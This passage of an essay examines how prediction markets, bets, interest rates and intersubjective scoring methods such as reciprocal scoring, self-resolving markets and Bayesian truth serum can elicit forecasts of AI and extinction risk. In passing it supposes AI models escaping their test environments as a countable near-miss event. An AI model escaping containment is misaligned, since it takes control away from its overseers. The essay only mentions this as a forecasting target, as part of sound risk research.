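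Forecasters may well respond to the incentive to understate extinction risk. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a half-joking Metaculus comment that the best strategy on extinction is to enter the lowest possible probability. Another participant replied that by 2100 the forecaster will almost certainly be dead, or Metaculus will be gone, or the points will no longer matter, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the points. That seems right, but points that matter too little to tempt anyone into lying also won't motivate an afternoon's research.

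*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* observes that people who overestimate an existential risk gradually lose money if they bet on it, whereas people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. Public reputation has a similar flaw. If the true risk of extinction were 1% a year, someone who called it zero would have an 82% chance of going twenty years without being visibly wrong, and in the other 18% of cases nobody would be left to point out the mistake.

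The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament anticipated this problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they tied most of the money to other things, such as persuading fellow participants or correctly predicting a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange. This gave participants a reason to work hard on the subject in general, but not to report an honest figure for extinction itself.

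### Paying the pessimist first

The argument about "no" shares assumed that the trader would otherwise save her money. But a pessimist can spend money before the catastrophe, so a sceptic can bet with her by paying her now and being repaid later if the world survives.

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. He also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI that does what its owner wants.

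At least two bets on similar terms followed, both with Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes the first, in which the sceptic sent €10,000 to PauseAI in 2024. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reports paying Colbourn $250.

| Bet | Sceptic pays first | Pessimist repays, adjusted for inflation | Yearly return if repaid |
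|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in 2030 | 5.5% |
| Colbourn and an animal-welfare donor, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 after the end of 2027 | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in 2030 | About 19% or more |

To see what such a bet reveals, take $100 now against $200 in five years. If the pessimist puts the chance of doom at *q* and ignores interest, she breaks even when:

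100 = 200 × (1 − *q*)

That gives a *q* of 50%. If money can earn 5% a year, $100 today is worth $128 in five years, so the equation becomes:

128 = 200 × (1 − *q*)

Now she breaks even at about 36%, so accepting the bet suggests she thinks the risk is at least that high, as long as she has no cheaper way to get $100.

Someone who expects doom can usually borrow more cheaply from a bank. On a five-year loan at 10%, she would repay $161 instead of $200, and if the world ends she won't have to repay the bank either. Even someone who is 90% sure of doom should therefore prefer the loan. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, apart from its value as a public debate. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Colbourn said that banks had turned him down because his income was irregular, and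 that loans against his cryptocurrency cost around 10%. He also wanted to show publicly that he was serious, and thought that money for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. Those are sensible reasons to take the bet, but they make it a poor measure of how likely he thought doom was.

The sceptic runs the risk that the pessimist will default. In the 2024 bet, the sceptic calculated that shares would earn about 20% after inflation over the period, so the bet was worthwhile if at least 60% of the repayment arrived. The risk of default also makes it harder to infer the pessimist's beliefs from the bet. If there is a 20% chance that she won't pay even if the world survives, her break-even risk in the five-year example drops from 36% to 20%.

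Collateral would protect the sceptic but defeat the pessimist's purpose, which is to have more money to spend before the catastrophe. If she must lock up $200 to receive $100, she has $100 less to spend than before the bet. Colbourn considered pledging his house but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract, so he relied mainly on his reputation. Relying on reputation limits these bets to people who already trust each other.

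The stakes are also mostly small. One of Caplan's readers noted that $100 is trivial compared with what Caplan or Yudkowsky would earn before their bet ended. Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two much larger bets in 2016 and was half-jokingly trying to exploit Caplan's habit of winning, so his bet isn't necessarily evidence of a strong view.

People stake far more when the winner can collect afterwards. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager on whether US output per person will grow at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. MacAskill's side breaks even if the probability is 20%, or somewhat higher if explosive growth would make them so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters.

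### What interest rates can show

Bond markets give many more people a chance to act on the same beliefs. Someone who doubts that humanity will survive to 2050 has less reason to save for it, and so does someone who expects AI to make everyone rich by then. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this reasoning to infer expectations about AI from asset prices. If investors expected either outcome soon, they would save less and borrow more, which would raise real interest rates.

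A simplified textbook formula shows the sizes involved:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + *γ* × yearly growth in consumption

Here *γ* measures how much people dislike having less in one year than in another. With impatience at 1% and *γ* at 1:

| What investors expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth and no extinction risk | 3% |
| 2% growth and a 5% risk of extinction each year | 8% |
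| 7% growth and no extinction risk | 8% |
| 2% growth and a 10% risk of extinction spread over 75 years | 3.1% |

In a forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. A trader who bets that rates will rise can profit as soon as other investors become worried, so the bet can pay out before any catastrophe.

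Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula treats growth as more of what people already buy. But if AI led to something new and very desirable, such as a treatment for ageing, people might save more now to afford it. That would push rates down, so low rates would be compatible with transformative AI arriving early.

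Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, adds another reason for interest rates to rise. In his model, AI takes over people's jobs and the income goes to whoever controls the AI. Richer households control more of it, so households compete to be wealthy when AI arrives. In the main scenarios, one-year interest rates reach 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

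Low rates are therefore some evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, though the objection about new goods weakens this evidence. High rates would be very weak evidence that investors expect catastrophe, since growth or a scramble for wealth could also produce them. Interest rates also can't help settle the usual disagreement over whether the risk this century is 1% or 10%. A 10% risk spread over 75 years adds only about 0.14 percentage points to the rate, which the effects of ordinary news about inflation or government debt would easily hide.

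### Disasters with survivors

If some people survive and the exchange keeps working, a "yes" share has some value. How much depends on *v*, the value to the trader of a dollar after the disaster, compared with a dollar if there is no disaster. A "yes" share then brings her an expected *qv*, while each dollar kept in cash is worth *qv* + 1 − *q*. So the most she will pay is:

*p* = *qv* ÷ (*qv* + 1 − *q*)

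For someone who believes the chance of the disaster is 10%:

| Value of a dollar afterwards (*v*) | Most she will pay for "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0 (extinction) | 0 cents |
| 0.1 | 1.1 cents |
| 0.5 | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 10 cents |
| 2 | 18.2 cents |

The last row could apply to a disaster that makes the trader poor without undermining the dollar's value. An Australian reader of *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* had thought about betting on nuclear war, but hesitated because the contracts pay in US dollars. He would have preferred payment in Australian dollars because he expected Australia's government to outlast most others.

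Prices are also misleading if a smaller disaster makes extinction more likely before the contract pays out. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI-assisted attack kills a million people by 2035, extinction by then has a 10% chance overall, and its chance rises to 40% if the attack happens. Traders only care about the futures in which they can collect, so they will price the attack at:

0.20 × (1 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.133

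A price of 13 cents would understate a 20% risk by about a third. The effect is usually tiny for contracts that end within a year, because the chance of extinction in that year is small.

This is a good argument for betting on smaller, more frequent events. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* suggests contracts on asteroids that pass between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, and nuclear or biotech accidents. An AI version might count how often a model escapes from its test environment. People would lose money whether they expected too many such events or too few.

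Experience with smaller disasters is mixed. The Kalshi COVID contracts that missed the Omicron wave were the regular, specific kind that experts had recommended. Schwarz, writing in Asterisk, sees evidence that markets help monitor known risks but not that they detect new ones. Near misses also can't settle how often an escape leads to something worse, so forecasters would still have to judge that.

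In Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets*, Hanson makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to let people trade tickets that admit the holder to a disaster shelter on a given date. A ticket keeps its value until very close to the catastrophe, and its price should rise when traders become more afraid. But the price would also depend on interest rates, the local economy and whether the guards would let ticket holders in. Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* proposes to remove some of these influences by having a subsidised market maker trade refuge tickets for holiday-resort tickets. If the price of a refuge ticket rose from three resort tickets to six, a change in general wealth would be unlikely to explain it.

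That could work for an engineered pandemic. It is much less promising for a hostile AI that could reach the refuge, because a ticket to a refuge that protects no one is as worthless as a "yes" share.

### Profiting from the disaster

Contracts that survivors can collect on create a moral hazard, because someone might cause the disaster to win the bet. Westenberg (2026), in *prediction markets are a sure sign that our civilisation is in decay*, gives the example of a government that wants a foreign leader dead. It could bet heavily on the death, wait for somebody to carry out the killing, and pay for the operation with the winnings. According to Westenberg, this argument was enough to end a DARPA programme in 2003.

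The danger of sabotage is greatest for unlikely events, which are also the ones where honest research earns least. If a sponsor opens a contract on an AI disaster at 1%, with *b* at $1,000, a researcher who correctly raises the estimate to 2% can expect to make $3.91. A saboteur who knows the disaster will happen can make almost $4,600. That wouldn't pay for a terrorist attack, but a busy market could offer much more, and an engineer responsible for a safety check might only need to skip it. Extinction doesn't pose this problem, because the saboteur couldn't collect either.

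In *What's Wrong with Betting on Death and Destruction?*, Boyd (2026) describes supporters of prediction markets as wanting to allow bets on everything, so that markets can gather as much information as possible. In the US, however, a 2010 amendment to the Commodity Exchange Act lets the CFTC block event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2011, the agency adopted Rule 40.11, which bars exchanges from listing contracts on those subjects. The CFTC's June 2026 proposal could change how it handles such contracts.

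The list does not include accidental AI disasters, although the act allows the agency to add similar activities. It plainly covers a contract on terrorists using AI to build a weapon, and probably covers one on an AI-assisted hacking attack, because hacking is a crime. An exchange interested in AI risk could more safely offer contracts on near misses that nobody has a reason to stage, or on published safety statistics.

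### What a policy prevented

Markets can't settle some questions about a disaster even if everyone survives it and the dollar keeps its value. Suppose a government wants to know whether requiring a licence for large training runs would reduce the risk. An exchange could offer one contract on a disaster if the requirement passes and another on a disaster if it doesn't, and refund trades on the contract whose condition isn't met. The difference between the two prices would reflect the government's reasons for acting as well as the effect of the requirement.

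| Conditions, each equally likely | Risk without the licence | Risk with it | Chance that the government adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4% | 2% | 20% |
| Alarming | 20% | 10% | 80% |

The licence halves the risk in both rows. But governments mostly adopt it in alarming conditions, so well-informed traders would price a disaster at 8.4 cents with the licence and 7.2 cents without it. A minister who compared the prices would conclude that the licence increased the risk. The bias can also make safety laws look more effective than they are, if the governments that pass them were already careful about AI.

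The government could remove the bias by drawing lots to decide whether to adopt the licence. The prices would then be 6 cents with it and 12 cents without it, which is the right comparison. But few governments would regulate AI by lottery, and even then only one of the two prices would be tested against an actual outcome. If the licence passes and no disaster follows, the exchange refunds everyone who bet on the world without it, including anyone who was right that a disaster would have happened without it.

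## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts when no outcome will be seen

An organiser who will never see an outcome can still pay forecasters now by comparing their forecasts with one another, a method called intersubjective scoring. This helps with extinction questions, where a payout after the event would be worthless, because forecasters receive the money within days. But it pays them for agreeing, even if what they agree on is false.

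### Predicting the other team

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version for distant events and the effects of policies. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two teams that can't communicate. Everyone forecasts the same question, and the organiser pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the *other* team's median.

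Suppose the question is how likely an AI catastrophe is by 2050 if the government starts requiring a licence for large training runs tomorrow. The five members of Team B say 2%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 30%, so their median is 5%. Each member of Team A receives $100, minus 20 cents times the square of the difference, in percentage points, between their forecast and that median. Someone who said 6% gets $99.80, and someone who said 20% gets $55. The Team B member who said 30% could have said 90% without changing anyone's pay on Team A.

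The organiser then asks the same question without the licence and subtracts one forecast from the other. Forecasters have to imagine that the government acts at once and that nothing else changes, so they don't need to guess what alarming news might have led to the licence. Such guesses distort the prices of conditional contracts.

### Why anyone would do the research

Forecasters who are paid only by comparison with other people's answers still have a reason to study the question if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the hope that the most accurate answer will then become a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

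Rewarding forecasters for matching each other can produce more than one equilibrium. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreeing on any of the three numbers is an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by switching alone.

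Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by adding some assumptions. Anna always does the research if the prize is large enough, and the others know that at least one such person is taking part. Everyone also expects careful research to lead to the same number. Bob and Charlie can then match Anna only by doing the research themselves.

For AI risk, the shakiest premise is that research leads to one number. People who have studied the subject for years still disagree, so Bob can't count on his own modelling to match Anna's figure. He may score better by submitting a number that everybody has already seen, such as Metaculus' 1% for human extinction, because two teams that copied it would agree perfectly.

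Friends on opposite teams could also agree on a number to report. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring the discussions and using more than two teams. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 methods of this general kind and describes a 2014 experiment that shows why such precautions matter. Gao and colleagues paid people over many rounds according to how their reports compared with other players' reports. The players quickly coordinated on false reports that paid better, while a group paid a flat fee was more truthful. Lehmann adds that the game was very easy to exploit and that telling the truth took no effort, which favoured the flat fee.

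Private information is a harder problem. Lehmann gives the example of a person who is rewarded for labelling a photograph the same way as a stranger. The person recognises an Iberian lynx but writes "lynx" because the stranger probably won't know the species. An engineer at an AI lab who knows something alarming about an unreleased model has the same reason to leave it out of a forecast that is scored against other people's.

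As a remedy, Karger and colleagues propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But whoever finds it must still persuade enough teammates to move the median, and the team can't find a secret that only the laboratory has by searching.

### A test on questions with answers

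In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on ten questions that would resolve on June 30, including new COVID cases in India, the price of oil and the number of earthquakes worldwide. They recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed basic checks or gave impossible answers. Participants gave five percentiles for each question.

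Everyone earned $5 and had a chance to win one of five $100 bonuses. The researchers randomly assigned how each person could win. Some competed to be closest to the real outcomes, and others to be closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. The rest entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter.

| Group | People | Error of the middle forecast | Error across all five percentiles | Minutes spent |
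|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The figures are median errors in standard deviations, where zero is the lottery group's average error and lower is better. That group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raise its average.

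On the middle forecast, people predicting superforecasters did about as well as people predicting outcomes (p = 0.40) and better than the lottery group (p = 0.001). Across all five percentiles, they did significantly worse than the outcome group (p = 0.03), and their lead over the lottery group was about two-thirds as large. The benefit also looks less secure in the averages, where their lead over the lottery group on the middle forecast was 0.12 with a standard error of about 0.07.

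Lehmann points out that this wasn't really the two-team method. Ordinary participants were predicting the forecasts of a much stronger group, so they had good reason to treat those forecasts as close to the truth. Skilled forecasters predicting their equals' forecasts might behave differently and might be better at colluding. The superforecasters were also competing for a prize based on real outcomes, although the instructions told participants otherwise. That prize rewarded them for accuracy, and a panel on human extinction would have no equivalent incentive.

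Participants don't seem to have been very good at guessing what superforecasters would say. Their median forecast was 133 earthquakes, close to the outcome group's 130, while the superforecasters said 180. The participants probably gave their own best estimates. The method's designers want this, but people who knew the other team better might not give theirs.

A 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues is more relevant to AI risk because it concerned unlikely events. According to Lehmann, scoring people against a combination of forecasts made them more accurate than giving them no incentive did, and about as accurate as scoring them with the Brier score did.

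### Thirteen pandemic policies

Karger and colleagues had already used the full two-team method in the summer of 2020. They recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records and asked how many Americans COVID would kill in 2020 and 2021. They also asked what the 2020 total would be under each of 11 policies and two bundles of policies, and what the 2021 total would be under five of those 13 options. The tournament lasted two weeks, and for the first four days forecasters couldn't see anyone else's answers.

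The teams ranked the policies similarly. The correlation between their rankings for deaths prevented in 2020 was 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order. The forecasters thought a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together prevent more than 40,000 deaths. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent almost no deaths that year.

Nobody can observe how many deaths a policy would have prevented, but the forecasts of total deaths did get an answer:

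| Year | Median forecast | 95th percentile | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | 450,000 | Just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | 110,000 | 300,000 | Just under 317,000 by September 29 |

With three months of 2021 left, deaths had passed a level that the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of exceeding. The forecasters made this very large error even though they had good track records and could win a prize for matching the other team.

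The policy rankings may still be sound, since an error that affects every forecast in the same way partly cancels when one forecast is subtracted from another. Later research found that banning large gatherings did little, as the forecasters had predicted. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was much stricter than most that American authorities imposed.

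After the tournament, 19 forecasters completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported something slightly different, by about 15% on average. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate".

In a separate paper from March 2022, three months before the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began, Karger and colleagues proposed using the method for existential risk. Top forecasters would predict one another's judgments about long-range scenarios, which explanations are insightful, and which policies would reduce risk most. The tournament's accuracy results so far don't test this idea, because they don't compare scoring rules.

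### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes scoring forecasters against someone who has seen more information than they had, rather than two equally informed teams against each other.

Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what he or she knows, and reports a new probability. After every report the market closes with some fixed probability, such as 5%, which would give an average of 20 reports. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. The organiser pays everyone else with Hanson's rule, but uses the final forecast in place of the outcome. If a forecaster changes the probability from *p* to *q* and the final forecast is *r*, then:

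payment = *b* × [*r* × ln(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))]

With *b* at $100, someone who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% earns about $17 if the market closes at 80%, and loses about $17 if it closes at 40%. She does best by reporting the closing forecast she expects on average. If she believes 70%, and expects later forecasters to be honest and better informed, she has no reason to expect the average close to be higher or lower than 70%, so her best report is 70%.

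A forecaster might still exaggerate, because later forecasters will see her number and may move towards it. This becomes less effective as more people add information of their own. The last forecasters get the flat fee because too few people come after them, but nobody knows when reporting whether the end is near. If there is a 5% chance of closing after each report and the last five forecasters get a flat fee, each forecaster has a 77% chance of being scored.

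This design also handles laziness better. Anna, Bob and Charlie could win the whole prize by all forecasting zero, but in this design people who repeat the market's opening forecast score zero because they haven't improved it.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if there are enough informed forecasters. Their proof assumes that forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, and that they all know this about one another. It also assumes that they start from the same probabilities before receiving private information, and that different information leads to different forecasts, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew. The forecasters' information must also be independent given the true answer, which means they don't share the same mistakes.

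People who forecast AI risk start from very different probabilities but read many of the same essays. Suppose a market opens at 10%, and one influential essay is good enough evidence to double the odds, which should raise the forecast to 18%. If five forecasters have read it and each treats it as new information, they will double the odds five times and reach 78%. An ordinary market also needs the independence assumption to guarantee honesty, but it would at least penalize these five if the outcome showed they were wrong. A self-resolving market scores them against the final forecast, so it would reward them for helping to inflate it.

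### Bayesian truth serum

In Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Suppose they are asked whether AI has more than a 5% chance of causing extinction this century. The typical prediction is that 20% of people will say yes, but 30% do. Because "yes" is more common than predicted, everyone who chose it earns ln(30 ÷ 20), or 0.41 points, while those who said no get ln(70 ÷ 80), or −0.13. A second score rewards accurate predictions of the split. People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so each person should expect her real opinion to be more common than the crowd predicts, which gives her a reason to state it.

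According to Lehmann, the original version needs many respondents and works only for questions with a fixed set of answers. Groups can also coordinate on dishonest answers that earn at least as high a reward. Most experiments don't really test the scoring, because the researchers simply tell people that honesty will maximise their reward. Telling people this can make their answers more honest. In one experiment, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but claimed they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. Those told that honesty would maximise their reward said 47%. That makes the method promising for experts who hide their views on AI risk, though their honest answers could still be wrong.

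### How LEAP's 23% became a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute used a form of intersubjective scoring in LEAP's first survey. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Panellists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

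The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% *chance* that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. The Effective Altruism Forum writer titotal explained why that was wrong and credited another user, Yarrow Bouchard, with spotting the problem.

Imagine an expert who believes rapid progress has a 23% chance. She thinks the panel might judge it wrongly, and is somewhat more likely to see rapid progress where there was none than to miss it. With numbers close to titotal's, her answer depends heavily on the question:

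| Question | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| What is the chance of rapid progress? | 23% |
| What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", if squared error decides the score? | 35% |
| What share will choose it, if plain distance decides the score? | 20% |

The second row assumes that the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress was rapid and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The last two assume that 86% of panellists would choose it in the first case and 20% in the second. LEAP uses squared error, so her best answer to the actual question is:

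0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

Inferring the experts' beliefs from the published figure is even harder. An expert who made those assumptions about the panel and answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance. If she expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, 23% would be her real belief. We can't tell from the average answer alone which is closer to what the experts believed.

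Many panellists probably didn't do this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, most of which described the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread it. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure which question the respondents were answering.

The institute corrected the wording in its report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". It defended the question itself on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about how fast AI has progressed, but the institute can still score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, gave the example of Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens but can still usefully predict what his peers will say and be rewarded if he is right. Karger also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of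 which rested on several pieces of evidence.

titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand, but wanted the institute to ask experts directly what they believed as well. They would give a probability for each scenario, then the chance that each would be the panel's most common choice, and then the share of the panel that would agree with them if they were right. Only the last two answers can be scored, but the first is the one most readers want. This seems a clear improvement, at the cost of a longer survey.

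Even after the correction, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still told readers of his blog in December 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers naturally take a percentage in a forecasting report as a probability, so organisers who score people on a vote need to say so next to the number.

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 LEAP question on AGI avoids part of the problem by asking for the chance of a majority vote. The answer is therefore a probability, but it still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the voters.

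### When everyone makes the same mistake

LEAP's voters in 2030 will know things that its forecasters didn't, so their votes can expose a mistake the forecasters shared. In reciprocal scoring, the other team knows no more about the future than the team being scored, and may well have made the same mistake.

The model in Karger and colleagues' 2021 paper shows what happens to someone who notices. A forecaster cares about the truth with weight *α* and about the prize for matching others with weight *π*. Her best report is:

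report = (*α* × her estimate of the truth + *π* × her guess at the others' average) ÷ (*α* + *π*)

If everyone's information is right on average, her own estimate matches what she expects the others to report, so she reports what she believes. If she instead believes a risk is 10% but expects the others to say 4%, she reports 7% when the prize and the truth matter equally to her, and 4.6% when the prize matters nine times as much. In the model, a larger prize leads to more research, but it also makes a well-informed dissenter hide more of what she has learned.

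Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to be biased, so assuming bias is a poor strategy. That is reasonable for the kinds of questions on which they built those records. But superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, and anyone who knows that has a reason to guess low when predicting their forecasts, whatever she believes herself.

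LEAP's experts made a similar mistake on the Forecasting Research Institute's programming question. They forecast 14% shortly before a model scored 33%. If the institute had split those experts into two teams, each team's median would presumably have been near 14%. Under the payment rule in the licence example, a forecaster who said 14% would have received the full $100, and one who correctly said 33% would have received about $28.

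Organisers can reduce the pressure to agree by asking forecasters to predict the views of several camps separately. Karger and colleagues describe related work by Scoblic and others on four schools of thought about China, in which the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. A version for AI questions could pay sceptics for predicting the pessimists' median and pessimists for predicting the sceptics'. Forecasters would gain nothing by giving up their own views, and each side would have a reason to understand the other, but the scores still wouldn't show which side was right.

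Where checking an outcome is expensive but possible, spot checks are better than reciprocal scoring. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still encourages honesty if there is only some chance that the outcome will be checked. An organiser could ask how 20 safety measures would each affect how often models misbehave, then pick one at random, run the experiment and pay everyone according to the result. Forecasters wouldn't know which measure the organiser would test, so they would have a reason to be honest about all 20. Spot checks can't be used for extinction, but they could replace reciprocal scoring for some other questions.

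The shared-error objection could be tested on AI benchmarks, where forecasters have tended to err in the same direction. The organiser would randomly assign experienced forecasters to outcome scoring, reciprocal scoring between equal teams, or a flat fee, and compare the size and direction of their errors. If forecasts were on average 5 points too low with outcome scoring and 10 points too low with reciprocal scoring, the pressure to agree would be worsening a shared error.

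The organiser could also give one member of each team accurate but little-known evidence, such as an unpublished test result, and see whether it moved the team's median. Everyone would also state a private belief, which would not affect their pay. If those private beliefs proved more accurate than the scored forecasts, organisers using reciprocal scoring should collect and publish both.
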